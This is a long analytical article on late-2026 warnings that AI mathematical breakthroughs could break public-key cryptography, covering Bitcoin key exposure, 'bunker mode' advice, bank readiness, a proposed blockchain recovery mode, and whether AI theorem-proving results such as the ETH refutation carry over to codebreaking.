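Now suppose that AI starts solving problems that had defeated equally good researchers, and that this persuades people that the researchers were less thorough than they had seemed. Perhaps they would have had only a 50 percent chance of finding the method. The same calculation now gives 33 percent:

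(0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The danger has more than tripled, although nobody has found anything wrong with the system. Pointing out that OpenAI's papers contained no attack was therefore not enough to answer the warnings.

The same reasoning can also be reassuring. If an AI with a 90 percent chance of finding the method searched for it and failed, the probability would drop to about 5 percent, below where it started. Green hoped for this kind of reassurance in July. It depends on someone running the search and publishing the failure, and companies have had little reason to announce that their models did not break something.

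None of this shows that a fast method exists, and an AI can't find a flaw that isn't there. Weaker evidence that encryption is safe isn't enough to conclude that it will fail. That conclusion also requires a reason to think the flaws are real, and in these early warnings only Pimpale tries to give one, with the suggestion about structure.

### "Might" and "will"

The warners also differ in how strongly they speak and in what they think could fail:

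| Who | When | What could fail | How strongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | July 29 | All the hard problems together | An exception to a hopeful forecast |
| Pimpale | September 9 | Every way for strangers to agree on a secret | AI has "a real shot" at proving it |
| Unnamed Johns Hopkins expert | Quoted October 12 | "Public key cryptography" | "Might" |
| Aaronson, in a later post quoted by Mowshowitz | November | Some systems now in use | "Will" |
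| benwr | December 1 | Any problem that is assumed to be hard | "In principle" |

Mowshowitz quotes Aaronson's firm forecast that some new algorithms "will break currently deployed cryptosystems", which is limited to some systems. Mowshowitz thinks that misreadings of this forecast set off a good deal of the panic that followed. Pimpale describes a much larger possible disaster, but he is much less sure of it than Aaronson is of his forecast. Neither man confidently predicted a disaster on that larger scale.

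Disclosures since then fit the limited version better. In their statement of December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic said that the weaknesses they had found were in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", and that NIST's post-quantum standards were unaffected. So at least some of the flaws were real, and generations of capable people had missed them or kept quiet. The statement doesn't support the idea that public-key encryption as a whole is impossible.

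None of the people in the table attached a probability to the warning. The best-known number in the October debate came from Haseeb Qureshi, who argued against alarm and put the chance that everything was fine at 95 percent. A cryptographer who agreed with him could still have sincerely said that we might lose public-key cryptography, because his estimate leaves a 5 percent chance that everything was not fine.

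## The warnings about cryptocurrencies and banks

Unlike most of the October warnings, Justin Drake's gave ordinary people something to do. On October 7, the day after OpenAI's release, he suggested on X that crypto holders "calmly begin planning for 'bunker mode'", and millions of people saw the post. Drake, the "Bitcoin researcher" in Fortune's article, is a senior researcher at the Ethereum Foundation, which supports Ethereum's development. Wise (2026) noted in *Initiate 'bunker mode' to protect crypto from AI, says Justin Drake* that Drake had already spent months warning about quantum computers.

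Drake wrote that it was "reasonable to brace for the possibility" that ECDSA would break before Q-day, "in the worst case in months not years" (Stone, 2026, *Could AI Crack Bitcoin's Locks?*). Wise reported this more strongly, as a prediction that AI would break elliptic-curve cryptography within months. Drake used "break" to mean recovering a secret key in about a week on existing hardware, such as a large cluster of graphics processors. He based his forecast on the speed of AI's progress in mathematics, not on a known flaw in ECDSA.

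He had some support among cryptographers. Stone cites a report in The Block, a crypto news site, that Matthew Green shared these concerns. This makes Green a slightly more likely source for Fortune's Johns Hopkins quote, but doesn't confirm it. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, agreed that the risk was real but told people not to rush to move their funds.

### Hiding the public key

Drake wanted holders to move their coins to new addresses that had never sent a payment. Roberts calls these "secret new addresses", which is misleading. The public key stays hidden, but anyone can see the address and its balance on the public ledger.

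A typical Bitcoin address contains only a hash of the owner's public key. A hash function scrambles its input into a short number, and nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the result. When the owner spends the coins, the transaction reveals the public key so that the network can check the signature. Anyone who could break ECDSA could then start calculating the secret key. If the address has never sent a payment, a thief has only the hash and would have to reverse it first. Hash functions, like symmetric ciphers, rely on thorough scrambling, so a discovery about elliptic curves would probably not help reverse them.

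Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor, Satoshi Nakamoto, gave the same advice in 2008, recommending a new pair of keys for every transaction to protect privacy. Many owners ignored it. Stone reports that Rafael Schultze-Kraft, co-founder of the data firm Glassnode, counted about 6.26 million bitcoins at addresses with visible public keys. That is roughly 31 percent of the supply, up from 24.8 percent in early 2021. About 4.33 million of these coins are exposed because people received money again at an address they had already spent from. The rest are at types of address that show the public key from the start, so a new address helps only if it is of a type that does not.

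Drake asked the largest holders to move first, and named Binance, Robinhood, Bitbank, Bitfinex and Tether. He said anyone who had to spend from a bunker address should immediately send the remaining coins to another unused address, ideally in the same block, the batch of transactions that the network confirms together. Spending from an address reveals its public key, so any coins left there would be exposed.

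This would work against the attack Drake described. Bitcoin adds a block about every ten minutes, so a thief who needed a week to recover a key would find the address empty. It would fail against a thief who could recover the key in a minute or two and take the coins while the owner's payment was still waiting for confirmation. Drake wrote that leaving bunker mode safely would require "post-AI cryptography", which Bitcoin does not have. Haseeb Qureshi made a similar objection, that moving coins protects them only until they are moved again.

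Drake also expected the first thieves to go after easier targets, such as Nakamoto's own coins, which would give everyone else some protection. That would protect their coins from theft but not from losing value. If someone emptied Nakamoto's wallets, people in bunker mode would still have all their bitcoins but might find very few buyers.

### Drake's December warning

Drake's advice had become more urgent by December 1, when EconoTimes' *Ethereum Researcher Flags AI Risk to Bitcoin, Ethereum Security* reported that he saw a window for attacks by ordinary computers in 2027 and 2028. Part of that window would fall before mid-2028, when Ethereum aimed to finish its protective upgrade.

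Two days later he said that AI had already found a better attack on elliptic curves and urged Binance to move the coins at two exposed addresses "ASAP". According to Basis Desk's *Drake Warns of AI Threat to Bitcoin and Ethereum Curves* (2026), a machine-written summary of a report by the crypto outlet Unchained, he said that custodians (firms that hold coins for other people) should move within eight to 12 weeks, but that individuals with less than $10 million did not need to act.

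Drake guessed that the strength of Bitcoin's curve might have dropped from 128 bits to about 85. Each lost bit halves an attacker's work, so losing 43 would reduce it by a factor of almost nine trillion. An attack would still need roughly 2,000 times as much computation as the factoring of RSA-260 in September, if Cook's estimate of about 74 bits for a number of that size is right. These figures would explain the exemption for smaller holders, because a thief who had to spend a large sum on each key would go after the richest addresses.

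But Drake called the figures "speculative best guesses" and said that the attack's running time was undisclosed. The cryptographer Jonas Nick described the evidence that 256-bit curves are broken as "very thin". Exchanges should already have been checking their exposed addresses, and Drake's estimate is another reason to do so, but it does not measure how weak the curve is.

### Payments that nobody can reverse

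Roberts expected Bitcoin and Ethereum to be prime targets because most banks could reverse a hacker's transactions, whereas blockchains treat transactions as final. On Bitcoin, a signature is the only authorization a payment needs. The computers that run the network check that the signature matches the public key, but the check does not show who made it. If a forged signature passes, the coins move, and no bank can hold the payment.

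A bank has other defenses. Even if a thief forges a customer's credentials, the bank may notice the unusual payment, call the customer or delay the transfer. If it discovers the theft later, it can correct its own records and ask the receiving bank to return the money.

A theft on October 29 showed both the strength and the limits of this contrast, although it did not involve broken encryption. Thieves took about $6.3 billion from the crypto exchange Binance. The company said that an attacker had used a compromised employee laptop to submit unauthorized withdrawals, according to Jones (2026), in *Binance Ties Security Incident to Compromised DevOps Laptop*. If the thieves had instead taken bitcoins from someone's private wallet, the owner could have done little to stop them.

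Binance had more options. It froze about $3 billion in assets, as Ishtiaque (2026) reported in *Binance Confirms $6.3B Security Breach, Freezes $3B in Assets*. Companies that issue digital tokens can often block them, and exchanges can refuse deposits from a known thief, but nobody can freeze a bitcoin on its own ledger. Binance also used its own reserves to restore the backing for about 90 percent of what users had lost. Onchain Diary's *Binance Hack* calls this "a balance-sheet repair, not a recovery", because the stolen coins were still gone. Customers of a rich exchange therefore have something like a bank's protection, as long as the exchange can afford to cover their losses.

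A blockchain's records can change if enough of its users agree. In 2016 most of the Ethereum network adopted new software to return money that a thief had taken from an investment fund called The DAO. Users knew which payments to undo in that case, but if ECDSA failed, a thief's signature would look exactly like the owner's, and users would struggle to decide whose claim to believe.

Banks would face a similar problem. A bank can easily reverse a payment once it knows the payment was fraudulent, but a forged signature is dangerous because it looks genuine. A bank can investigate a few hundred disputed payments by calling customers and reading old records. It would have much more trouble if huge numbers of customers denied making payments and it could no longer trust its own evidence.

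Banks also use public-key systems to identify each other and to protect connections between their computers. PYMNTS's *AI Math Breakthroughs Put Bank Encryption on Notice* (2026) says that every online banking login, card payment and digitally signed contract depends on a hardness assumption. This slightly overstates the dependence, because banks also use symmetric keys, including to check many chip card payments. Still, banks can't replace millions of automated messages a day with telephone calls, and reversing transactions can't make customers' records private again after someone has decrypted them.

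Banks may have a bigger advantage in decision-making, because a bank's managers can order an upgrade, while a blockchain's users have to agree on one. Standard Chartered cited the slowness of Bitcoin's decentralized governance as a concern when it halved its 2027 price forecast to $100,000, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls below $41,000 in steepest weekly drop since at least 2022* (2026).

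### Who warned about banks

Few bankers appeared in Fortune's article or in the wider October debate, and most of the finance people who spoke up worked in cryptocurrency or invested in it. Eric Schiffer warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" after the Binance theft, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. He was talking about break-ins, which do not require new mathematics.

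The warnings about banks came mainly from regulators and drew wide attention only in late November. The Bank of England named advanced AI, alongside quantum computing, as a risk to cryptography, according to PYMNTS. The bank said in its financial stability report that a failure of important encryption methods could undermine trust in financial contracts, transactions and legal records, according to Kommersant's *Нейросети подбирают ключи к банкам* (2026), a Russian summary of Financial Times reporting.

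This worry is broader than the one about stolen coins. A loan agreement is useful only if a court accepts that the borrower signed it and that nobody has changed it since. If people could forge digital signatures, borrowers could also deny real ones, and a bank couldn't fix that by reversing a payment.

The Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, also spoke about AI that month. According to Kommersant, he said that the leading laboratories were in a phase of exponential growth and were being rather cautious about releasing new models. These remarks were about the pace of AI and were not a forecast that bank encryption would fail.

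The same article gives discouraging figures on banks' preparations. The European Banking Authority surveyed 85 banks and found that only 8 percent had begun carrying out a plan to move to quantum-resistant methods. Two-thirds did not have a complete list of the encryption they were using. Hong Kong's regulator rated its banks' readiness at 2.3 out of 10. A G7 expert group had earlier proposed finishing the move by 2035, which would be far too late in Drake's worst case.

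These figures measure preparations for quantum computers, so they aren't evidence about whether AI can break encryption. But they make it harder to dismiss the warnings on the grounds that banks can reverse payments. A bank that doesn't know where it uses RSA can't replace it quickly.

Investors seem to have shared Roberts's view that coins were in more danger. On December 3, a day after the NSA and two other US agencies said that AI companies had found weaknesses in some cryptography, bitcoin fell 11.8 percent to $51,912. Stocks were flat that day and gold rose, and Causa Markets' *Bitcoin −11.8% in bitcoin* (2026) concluded that investors saw a risk specific to bitcoin's signatures. That is plausible, but it is based on one day's prices and shows only what investors feared.

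Gautam Chhugani, an analyst at the brokerage Bernstein, was more optimistic about Bitcoin's developers. He said that bitcoin's price had become "a prediction market" on whether an upgrade would arrive before quantum computers did, according to Tangermann (2026), in *Bitcoin Crashes as NSA Sparks Fears of Crypto Apocalypse*. But his description leaves out the attack by ordinary computers that worried Drake.

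### Would a thief steal quietly?

Roberts took the idea of a quiet thief from TBPN. A massive theft would probably destroy the value of the coins, so someone with a secret way to break ECDSA would gain more from a series of small thefts.

This advice is sensible for a thief who wants money, keeps the proceeds in coins and is the only person with the method. But a hostile government might want the panic more than the coins, and a thief could also profit from the panic by going short, which means betting that the price will fall.

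The investor Chamath Palihapitiya described such a plan on the podcast *Moonshots* on October 21. In his version, quoted by Stone, a thief would use AI to empty Nakamoto's wallet, go short and "then tell people" about it. Palihapitiya and TBPN agree that a spectacular theft would ruin the price, but they disagree about whether a thief would want that. Palihapitiya's thief would also need an exchange that was still willing and able to pay out on the bet.

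(The evidence offered on the podcast was poor. Palihapitiya's co-host Alexander Wissner-Gross pointed to an Anthropic post in which Claude had worked out how the US government's official elliptic curves were generated in the 1990s. Anthropic had said plainly that this was not a break, and Bitcoin uses a different curve.)

The Binance case also casts doubt on TBPN's assumption that people would recognize a large theft as a failure of the mathematics. The price display on Jones's article the next day showed bitcoin down only about 2.4 percent after a very large theft. Buyers could attribute the theft to a compromised laptop and had no reason to think that their own coins were at risk. A thief who could break ECDSA might therefore be able to steal more than TBPN supposed, as long as the victims blamed a leaked key. A theft from a famous wallet whose coins had not moved for years would be much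 harder to explain that way.

Waiting also makes sense for a thief only if nobody else finds the method. That is less reasonable to hope for now that several companies have models that can search for the same flaw than it was when a discovery might depend on one brilliant mathematician. OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses separately. A thief who expected a rival, a published paper or an upgrade within months would have good reason to hurry.

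Another gap in the argument appeared in early December, when the price collapsed without any known theft of this kind. Stone (2026) pointed out in *Why Bitcoin Fell After the NSA's Cryptography Warning* that the agencies' statement named no algorithm or coin. But James Butterfill, head of research at the crypto investment firm CoinShares, attributed much of the selling to fears about cryptographic security, according to Inquisitr's *Bitcoin falls 13% to lowest since August 2024 after NSA quantum warning* (2026). By December 5 bitcoin was below $41,000, about half its level on November 4. More than half of that decline came before the statement, with the price already down to around $59,000, so encryption fears can't account for all of it. Whatever the cause, a thief who had been quietly collecting and keeping bitcoins since early November would have lost about half the value of the earliest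 ones.

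## The case that the alarm was excessive

On October 8, two days after OpenAI's release, Haseeb Qureshi, managing partner of the cryptocurrency investment firm Dragonfly, posted an essay on X called "Against Cryptographic Doomerism". It also circulated in Chinese as *Dragonfly：AI 或加速密码学风险，区块链需要提前设计恢复模式* (2026). In it, Qureshi says that a mathematical break of public-key cryptography would threaten his industry's existence, and that nobody can put the risk at zero. The essay is much less reassuring than Fortune's portrayal of him as the calm voice of the debate, who saw a 95 percent chance that "everything is totally fine".

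He objects to Justin Drake's response to the risk. He compares "bunker mode" to telling people to hoard supplies because the world is ending. He argues that a few careful owners might keep their coins, but if thieves were stealing and dumping everyone else's, the saved coins would be worthless too. He wants whole blockchains to prepare together.

Fortune's unnamed Johns Hopkins expert was almost certainly Matthew Green. Qureshi's essay quotes Green as writing on October 8, in a reply to two other people on X, that he thought we might lose public-key cryptography. Roberts linked to the essay, and his unattributed quote is nearly identical. If so, the starkest sentence in the Fortune article was a passing reply on social media by a cryptographer who had been hopeful about AI codebreaking in July. Green's expertise makes the remark worth taking seriously, but it is a single line with no reasoning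 to check.

### Where the 95 percent came from

Qureshi wrote that nobody can know how likely a fundamental weakness in encryption is, that the chance is perhaps low, and that he would assume 5 percent for the sake of discussion. The 95 percent chance that encryption is safe is the remainder of that assumption, not an estimate. He gave no calculation to support it, and he said that he is not a cryptographer.

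The assumed 5 percent covers only a mathematical discovery that would let ordinary computers work out secret keys from public ones. He leaves out quantum computers because building one takes years of visible engineering. He also gives no time frame, so the figure could refer to the next year or the next thirty years.

He assumes the number, then uses it to argue for action. Nobody would trust a wallet with a 95 percent chance of protecting their money. Cryptographers aim for a failure probability of around 2^-128, or about one in 340 trillion trillion trillion.

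A small calculation supports him. Suppose someone holds $100,000 in bitcoin and accepts Fortune's reassuring figure of 5 percent as the chance of losing all of it. The average loss is $5,000, so a precaution that costs $1,000, or 1 percent of the holding, is worth buying if it removes more than a fifth of the danger.

Whether bunker mode was such a precaution is another matter. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a hurried move carries a 2 percent chance of losing the coins to a mistake or a fraud. Suppose also that after a break, coins in a bunker address would keep only a fifth of their value, because the price would collapse. Then:

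Gain from moving: 5% × 20% = 1% of the holding

Cost of moving in a hurry: 2% of the holding

A careful move might cost almost nothing, and waiting to do it properly adds little risk. Even if the whole 5 percent risk fell within the next six months, which is close to Drake's worst case, a week's delay would add only about 0.2 percentage points. This is a better argument for calm than the 95 percent figure because it doesn't depend on knowing whether elliptic curves are sound.

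### Qureshi's recovery plan

Qureshi thought blockchains needed a plan more than banks did, because a bank can check its customers' identities again and switch to new cryptography, while a blockchain would have no way to show who owned what if anyone could calculate anyone else's key.

He proposed that every major blockchain add a "cryptographic recovery mode". At its next upgrade, a chain would gain a second signature system built only from hash functions, which would be slow, expensive and very unpleasant to use. Each owner would create a backup key in this system and link it to an ordinary address. Linking would be optional at first, but after a few months the network would reject payments from anyone who had not done it. People would keep using ECDSA day to day. If someone broke it, the network's validators, who approve transactions, could vote to activate the recovery mode without waiting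 for new software. After that, ECDSA signatures alone would no longer move coins. The chain would run very slowly, but its ownership records would survive.

Roberts wrongly described this as leaving "a clunky copy of everyone's transactions". The backup is a second key, and nobody copies any transactions.

Some owners would miss the deadline. To help many of them recover their funds, Qureshi borrows an idea from Vitalik Buterin. Most modern wallets start from a seed phrase, a list of words that the software hashes to produce the secret key. The wallet uses elliptic curves only in the next step, to compute the public key. A thief who worked backward from the public key would therefore get the secret key but not the words. The true owner could prove knowledge of the words without revealing them, with a zero-knowledge proof. Buterin (2024), in *How to hard-fork to save most users' funds in a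 quantum emergency*, argued that Ethereum was already well placed to recover this way and that few users would lose their funds.

If Buterin is right, Qureshi overstates the contrast with banks. A chain whose users mostly have seed phrases could recover a lot even without preparing, if people agreed on when the thefts began and reversed all later transactions. Bitcoin's oldest wallets predate seed phrases, so this would not help their owners.

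Owners with neither a backup key nor a seed phrase would have to produce an ordinary signature and solve a computing puzzle that is harder for larger balances and doubles in difficulty every day. In Qureshi's example, an owner of 100 ether (Ethereum's currency) faces 100 units of work after one day, 200 after two and 400 after three. At that rate, the work would reach 6,400 units after a week and more than 50 billion after a month, so anyone slow to hear the news would probably lose their coins.

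The race is meant to favor the owner, because a thief has to break the key before starting on the puzzle. The break Drake described takes about a week per key, which gives the owner a real advantage. That advantage disappears if the thief has collected keys in advance, and a thief with a large computing cluster might solve the puzzle faster than the owner could. Validators could respond by making the puzzle impossible to solve, which would permanently freeze the remaining coins.

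The enrollment period has a similar weakness. Owners would use ECDSA to link their backup keys, so someone who could already forge signatures might link their own key to another person's address. The plan works much better if everyone enrolls before anyone can forge signatures, which is a reason to start early, as Qureshi wanted. He conceded that he had surely missed important details.

Qureshi's demands on governance may be harder to accept than the cryptography. Blockchains could keep up when cryptographers took years to test a scheme, but he expected AI to do ten years of that work in months, or even overnight. He therefore wanted speed to take priority over decentralization in a crisis, even if that meant looser voting rules and more power for validators. But validators who can suspend everyone's signatures in an emergency can also do it by mistake or on a government's orders, and many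 people hold these coins because no small group has that power.

Dragonfly's investments give Qureshi a reason to want an answer that keeps people in the market, and he says large investors had already asked him whether the industry had one. But he is frank about the danger, which makes the essay hard to dismiss as salesmanship. He argued that "don't panic" was becoming an inadequate message. He thought Cold War civil defense drills had made the public take nuclear war seriously, even though hiding under a desk would not stop a bomb.

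### The replies to Drake

Yehuda Lindell, head of cryptography at the exchange Coinbase, called Drake's idea "the very definition of FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt), which is crypto slang for scaremongering. Torpey (2026) reported the remark in *Cryptographers Urgently Debating Whether AI Could Break Bitcoin's Security 'in Months'*. Lindell was probably among the "other crypto experts" Roberts did not name.

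According to Stone, Lindell's reason was that there was "no evidence whatsoever" of any weakening in the mathematics. Cryptographers had tested it for decades without finding a fatal flaw. Bitcoin adds to that record, because its security depends on an unproved mathematical assumption and there has long been a large reward for breaking it. Anyone who could break the curve could have taken some of the 6.26 million coins at addresses with visible public keys, which were worth about $500 billion at early November's price.

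This is strong evidence about the people who had tried by October, but Drake's warning was a forecast about AI systems that had only just become good at mathematics. Lindell could also speak only about public evidence, and according to Mowshowitz, unpublished findings at OpenAI and Anthropic prompted the official warnings in December. Lindell's objection is stronger against the word "months", for which Drake offered little support.

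Other critics worried about how frightened people would react. Lucien Bourdon, an analyst at Trezor, which makes devices for storing keys, warned that a mass migration would help phishing gangs, according to FintecDaily's *加密货币要进「掩体模式」？AI 真能破解钱包吗？* (2026). Even without a mathematical breakthrough, criminals can send urgent messages telling people to move their coins to a "safe" address. Buterin said he had lost more money in botched transfers than in hacks.

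Drake agreed with much of this. He had asked for a calm and controlled migration, and warned that a panicked one would do far more harm than good. Buterin approved of keeping long-term savings at addresses that had never sent a payment. In practice, the two disagreed mainly about urgency. Wise was harsher, and complained that Drake was explaining a well-known precaution as though it were new.

Optimists received some support on October 16, when Anthropic announced that Claude had solved a 25-year-old puzzle about the elliptic curves in US government standards. The NSA had supplied unexplained numbers, called seeds, for generating the curves, and cryptographers had long suspected that it chose them to create a back door. In less than half an hour, Claude traced the seeds to an ordinary random-number program that took its starting values from a computer's clock in 1997 and 1998. FintecDaily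 presents this as evidence that AI can strengthen confidence in cryptography as well as damage it. The result supports that view by making a deliberate back door in those curves less likely, but it doesn't change how hard it is to recover a secret key from an honestly chosen curve.

In December the Bitcoin entrepreneur Adam Back made a narrower case against haste, after the NSA called for a faster move to post-quantum systems. EconoTimes' *Adam Back Questions NSA Push for Quantum-Resistant Standards* (2026) reports that he accepted there might be reason to hurry with encryption to protect data, but doubted that signatures were as urgent. The distinction is sound because recorded messages stay at risk for years, whereas a forged signature is useful only while people still accept that kind of signature. But replacing signatures on a blockchain takes years of debate and coding, and an owner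 whose coins are stolen before the work is finished has no remedy.

### What the market's calm was worth

Fortune also reassured readers that the news had "created barely a ripple in the market", though Roberts gives no prices. Bitcoin was still at roughly $80,000 on November 4, four weeks after the release, but it fell by half over the next month.

A calm bitcoin market in October could rule out only a large change in investors' view of the risk. If investors had gone from seeing no danger to seeing a 5 percent chance that bitcoin would become worthless, its price should have fallen by about 5 percent. A 1 percent chance would justify a fall of about 1 percent, which is hard to distinguish from an ordinary day's trading. The price would also have moved very little if buyers expected an upgrade to arrive in time. And it could not reflect a discovery that someone had kept secret and not used.

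By the same arithmetic, bitcoin's 11.8 percent fall on December 3 is what one would expect if investors had gone from seeing no chance of total loss to seeing a chance of about 12 percent. If they had already assumed Qureshi's 5 percent, they would have had to raise that to about 16 percent. Both figures are probably too high, because some of the selling was forced. When traders have borrowed to bet on a rising price, exchanges close their positions as it falls, which pushes it down further. EconoTimes' *Dragonfly Managing Partner Says ECC Migration Timeline Could Be Months, Not Years* (2026) links to a report of about $2 billion in losses on crypto derivatives.

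The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter, argued that the market was overpricing the risk. In a Chinese version on FintecDaily, it put the loss across all cryptocurrencies at $200 billion in 48 hours. It noted that much of the information driving prices down in the final 12 hours was not new, and it attributed much of the fall to sentiment. That may be right, since the agencies had not identified any broken algorithm. It was still poor trading advice, because someone who bought bitcoin at the December 3 price of about $52,000 had lost about a fifth of the money by December 5.

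Bank analysts also urged calm. On December 1, Brian Essex of JPMorgan and Daragh Maher and Ella Hewitt of HSBC wrote that there was no evidence of a break in any mainstream encryption algorithm, according to FintecDaily's *AI先于量子“摧毁”密码学，区块链“根基不再”？* (2026). Cybersecurity shares had risen amid talk of newly found weaknesses and a rumor that a German agency was investigating whether someone had broken 2,048-bit RSA. JPMorgan suspected that traders had mistaken theoretical weaknesses found by AI for a working attack. No one has since shown that the analysts were wrong about RSA. But on December 2 the NSA called for an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography, citing private disclosures from AI companies that outside analysts could not see.

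By December 4 Qureshi had grown more worried. EconoTimes reports that he now thought the evidence leaned toward a weakening of elliptic curves, though perhaps not a fatal one, and that blockchains might need to replace them within months. He had been swayed by Drake's confidence and by the odds on Polymarket, a betting site. Both are weak evidence. Drake had called his own figures speculative, and the odds were not independent of his views because bettors could read his posts. Qureshi also pointed to the NSA's urgency, which is better evidence because the agency had heard from the companies directly. He thought AI could help rewrite the software, but that getting people to agree on the change quickly would be harder.

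## Whether skill at open problems carries over to breaking encryption

People who called for calm in October could point out that OpenAI had published theorems, which are proved statements, whereas a codebreaker needs an algorithm. An algorithm is a list of steps that produces an answer, and to break a cipher it has to finish within a useful time. The main factual disagreement was whether an AI that excels at proving theorems would also find algorithms fast enough to break a cipher.

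The toy RSA key from earlier, 3,233, illustrates the gap. By a theorem of Fermat, if 3,233 were prime, then raising 2 to the power 3,232 and dividing by 3,233 would leave a remainder of 1. It doesn't:

2^3,232 mod 3,233 = 1,581

The calculation shows that 3,233 is not prime and so must have smaller factors, but it doesn't reveal that they are 61 and 53. A laptop can do the same calculation for a real 617-digit key almost instantly, also without revealing the owner's primes.

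### Famous theorems that leave encryption alone

OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture shows that computers probably can't solve certain problems quickly, so it doesn't provide a method for breaking encryption. It also provides little reassurance that RSA and ECDSA are secure, because it concerns the hardest cases of optimization problems, such as finding the best way to split a network in two, which neither system uses.

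L = BPL is about computers with very little memory. L is the set of yes-or-no problems that such a computer can solve by following fixed steps, and BPL is the set it can solve if it may also flip coins and occasionally be wrong. OpenAI's model proved that the two sets are the same. Aaronson wrote that nobody had seriously doubted it. An attacker already has plenty of memory and can flip as many coins as they like, so the theorem gives them no new power. (Keys still have to be random. Their randomness stops other people from guessing them, which is a different use of chance.)

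The Riemann hypothesis sounds more threatening, because RSA keys are made from primes. On November 20 Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved it, with 17.4 million lines of Lean. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) explains the hypothesis by treating each number x as if it had a 1/ln(x) chance of being prime. The hypothesis is that those odds predict the number of primes up to n with an error of not much more than √n.

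About one in 710 numbers of 1,024 bits, the size of the primes in a 2,048-bit RSA key, is prime. Mathematicians have known the basic proportion since 1896. It helps someone find a prime to use, but it doesn't show which two primes somebody else chose.

Codebreakers also did not need to wait for the proof. If a fast factoring method relied on the hypothesis being true, it would have worked just as well in 2025. Anyone could have run it and checked the factors by multiplying them.

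Some of the November coverage blurred the difference between a theorem and a method. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) appeared with the summary that if AI solved P versus NP, everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets would be at risk. A proof that P and NP are equal might be disastrous if it came with a practical method, but experts expect that they differ, and a proof of that would not break any encryption.

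### AI also finds procedures

AI can find new algorithms as well as prove theorems, and the October release included several. One multiplies two n-by-n grids of numbers in about n^2.25 steps, where the best earlier method took about n^2.373. Another quickly estimates the number of ways to pair off every point in a network. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects a network, a problem on which Dana Moshkovitz had spent about two years. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that they credited the main ideas entirely to AI.

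Lance Fortnow has long argued that such progress need not endanger encryption. In 2022 he described "Optiland", a future in which people get nearly all the benefits of P = NP without losing cryptography. On November 4, 2026, he wrote in *Another Step Towards Optiland* that he had failed to imagine AI finding his proofs for him within five years. He then asked what, apart from breaking codes, anyone could do with P = NP that they could not already do without it.

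There is good reason to think that skill at open problems might not carry over to codebreaking. Theorems that interest mathematicians are usually true for a reason, and a model trained on many proofs can learn where to look for it. A properly chosen secret key is a random number, so mathematical intuition doesn't help anyone guess it.

But a codebreaker can look for a mathematical flaw in the system that produces a public key from a secret one, instead of guessing keys. Whether there is a shortcut for recovering the secret key is an open problem, and AI had become very good at open problems. The randomness of keys protects only against guessing, so it wouldn't stop an AI that found a shortcut.

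### The exponential time hypothesis

On October 26, OpenAI and Anthropic announced a result that is harder to dismiss because it overturned a hardness assumption. Russell Impagliazzo, who named Cryptomania and Minicrypt, had proposed that assumption, the exponential time hypothesis, with Ramamohan Paturi in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle with a row of on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches, at least one of which must be in its stated position. The task is to determine whether any setting of the switches satisfies every rule.

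With n switches there are 2^n settings, so each extra switch doubles the work of trying them all. Researchers had found faster methods, but the hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c greater than zero, so the minimum work would still double each time n grew by a fixed amount. Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume this or something stronger, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026).

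The hypothesis is false. Models at the two companies each found a faster method on October 16. Fortnow (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, gives the time taken by OpenAI's method as roughly 2 to the power of

n × (log log n / √log n)

multiplied by some constant. The fraction in brackets shrinks toward zero as n grows, which is enough to refute the hypothesis, but it shrinks extremely slowly. If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are to base 2, the fraction is about 0.97 for a million switches. With one switch for every atom in the observable universe, or about 10^80, it would still be about a half.

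In practice, the method is ordinary exhaustive search on any puzzle that fits in a computer's memory. Using the original paper's settings, Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that a puzzle would need about 2^131,071 switches or rules, a number with more than 39,000 digits, before the method did anything other than try every combination.

Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, and Cook (2026) described another in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month later. A simpler method may also be faster, but Fortnow predicts that none will ever beat the software that engineers already use for these puzzles.

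Even a fast method for 3-SAT might not help much against RSA. 许 (2026), in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, points out that many practical problems, including some from cryptography, can be written as 3-SAT. But a direct translation of a 2,048-bit RSA key has more than a million true-or-false variables, because multiplying two 1,024-bit numbers by the schoolbook method takes more than a million one-bit products. Cutting the work from 2^1,000,000 steps to 2^970,000 would not help an attacker, who could already try every possible prime in fewer than 2^1,024 steps. Fortnow makes the same objection about other famous problems, such as the traveling salesman problem, for which the new method offers no improvement.

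RSA never depended on the hypothesis. The known ways of factoring already took less than exponential time, as the inventors' estimates show. They estimated that factoring a 100-digit number would take about 170,000 times as long as factoring a 50-digit number. If the growth had been exponential, a 200-digit number would have taken about 28 billion times as long as a 100-digit number, but they estimated about 50 million times as long.

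Aaronson's reaction is a reasonable guide to how much the result should change anyone's mind about encryption in general. He lowered his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97 percent to 95, then raised it to 96 after November 23, when both companies released proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic version of P ≠ NP.

### How often the experts were wrong

The refutation may matter more as evidence of what experts can miss than as an algorithm. Capable people had tried for 27 years to get around the hypothesis and failed, and then two AI models did so on the same day. The assumptions behind encryption are supported in the same way, by capable people's failure to get around them.

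A fair assessment has to include the cases where the experts were right. These are the results that bear most directly on computing, along with the Riemann hypothesis:

| Question | What experts expected | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes |
| Are L and BPL the same? | Yes | Yes |
| Do VP and VNP differ? | Yes | Yes |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Opinion was divided | Yes |
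| Could a yes-or-no lookup device let a quantum computer carry out any operation efficiently? | Mostly no | Yes |
| What is the lowest possible exponent for multiplying grids of numbers? | Many were confident it was 2 | 9/4 |
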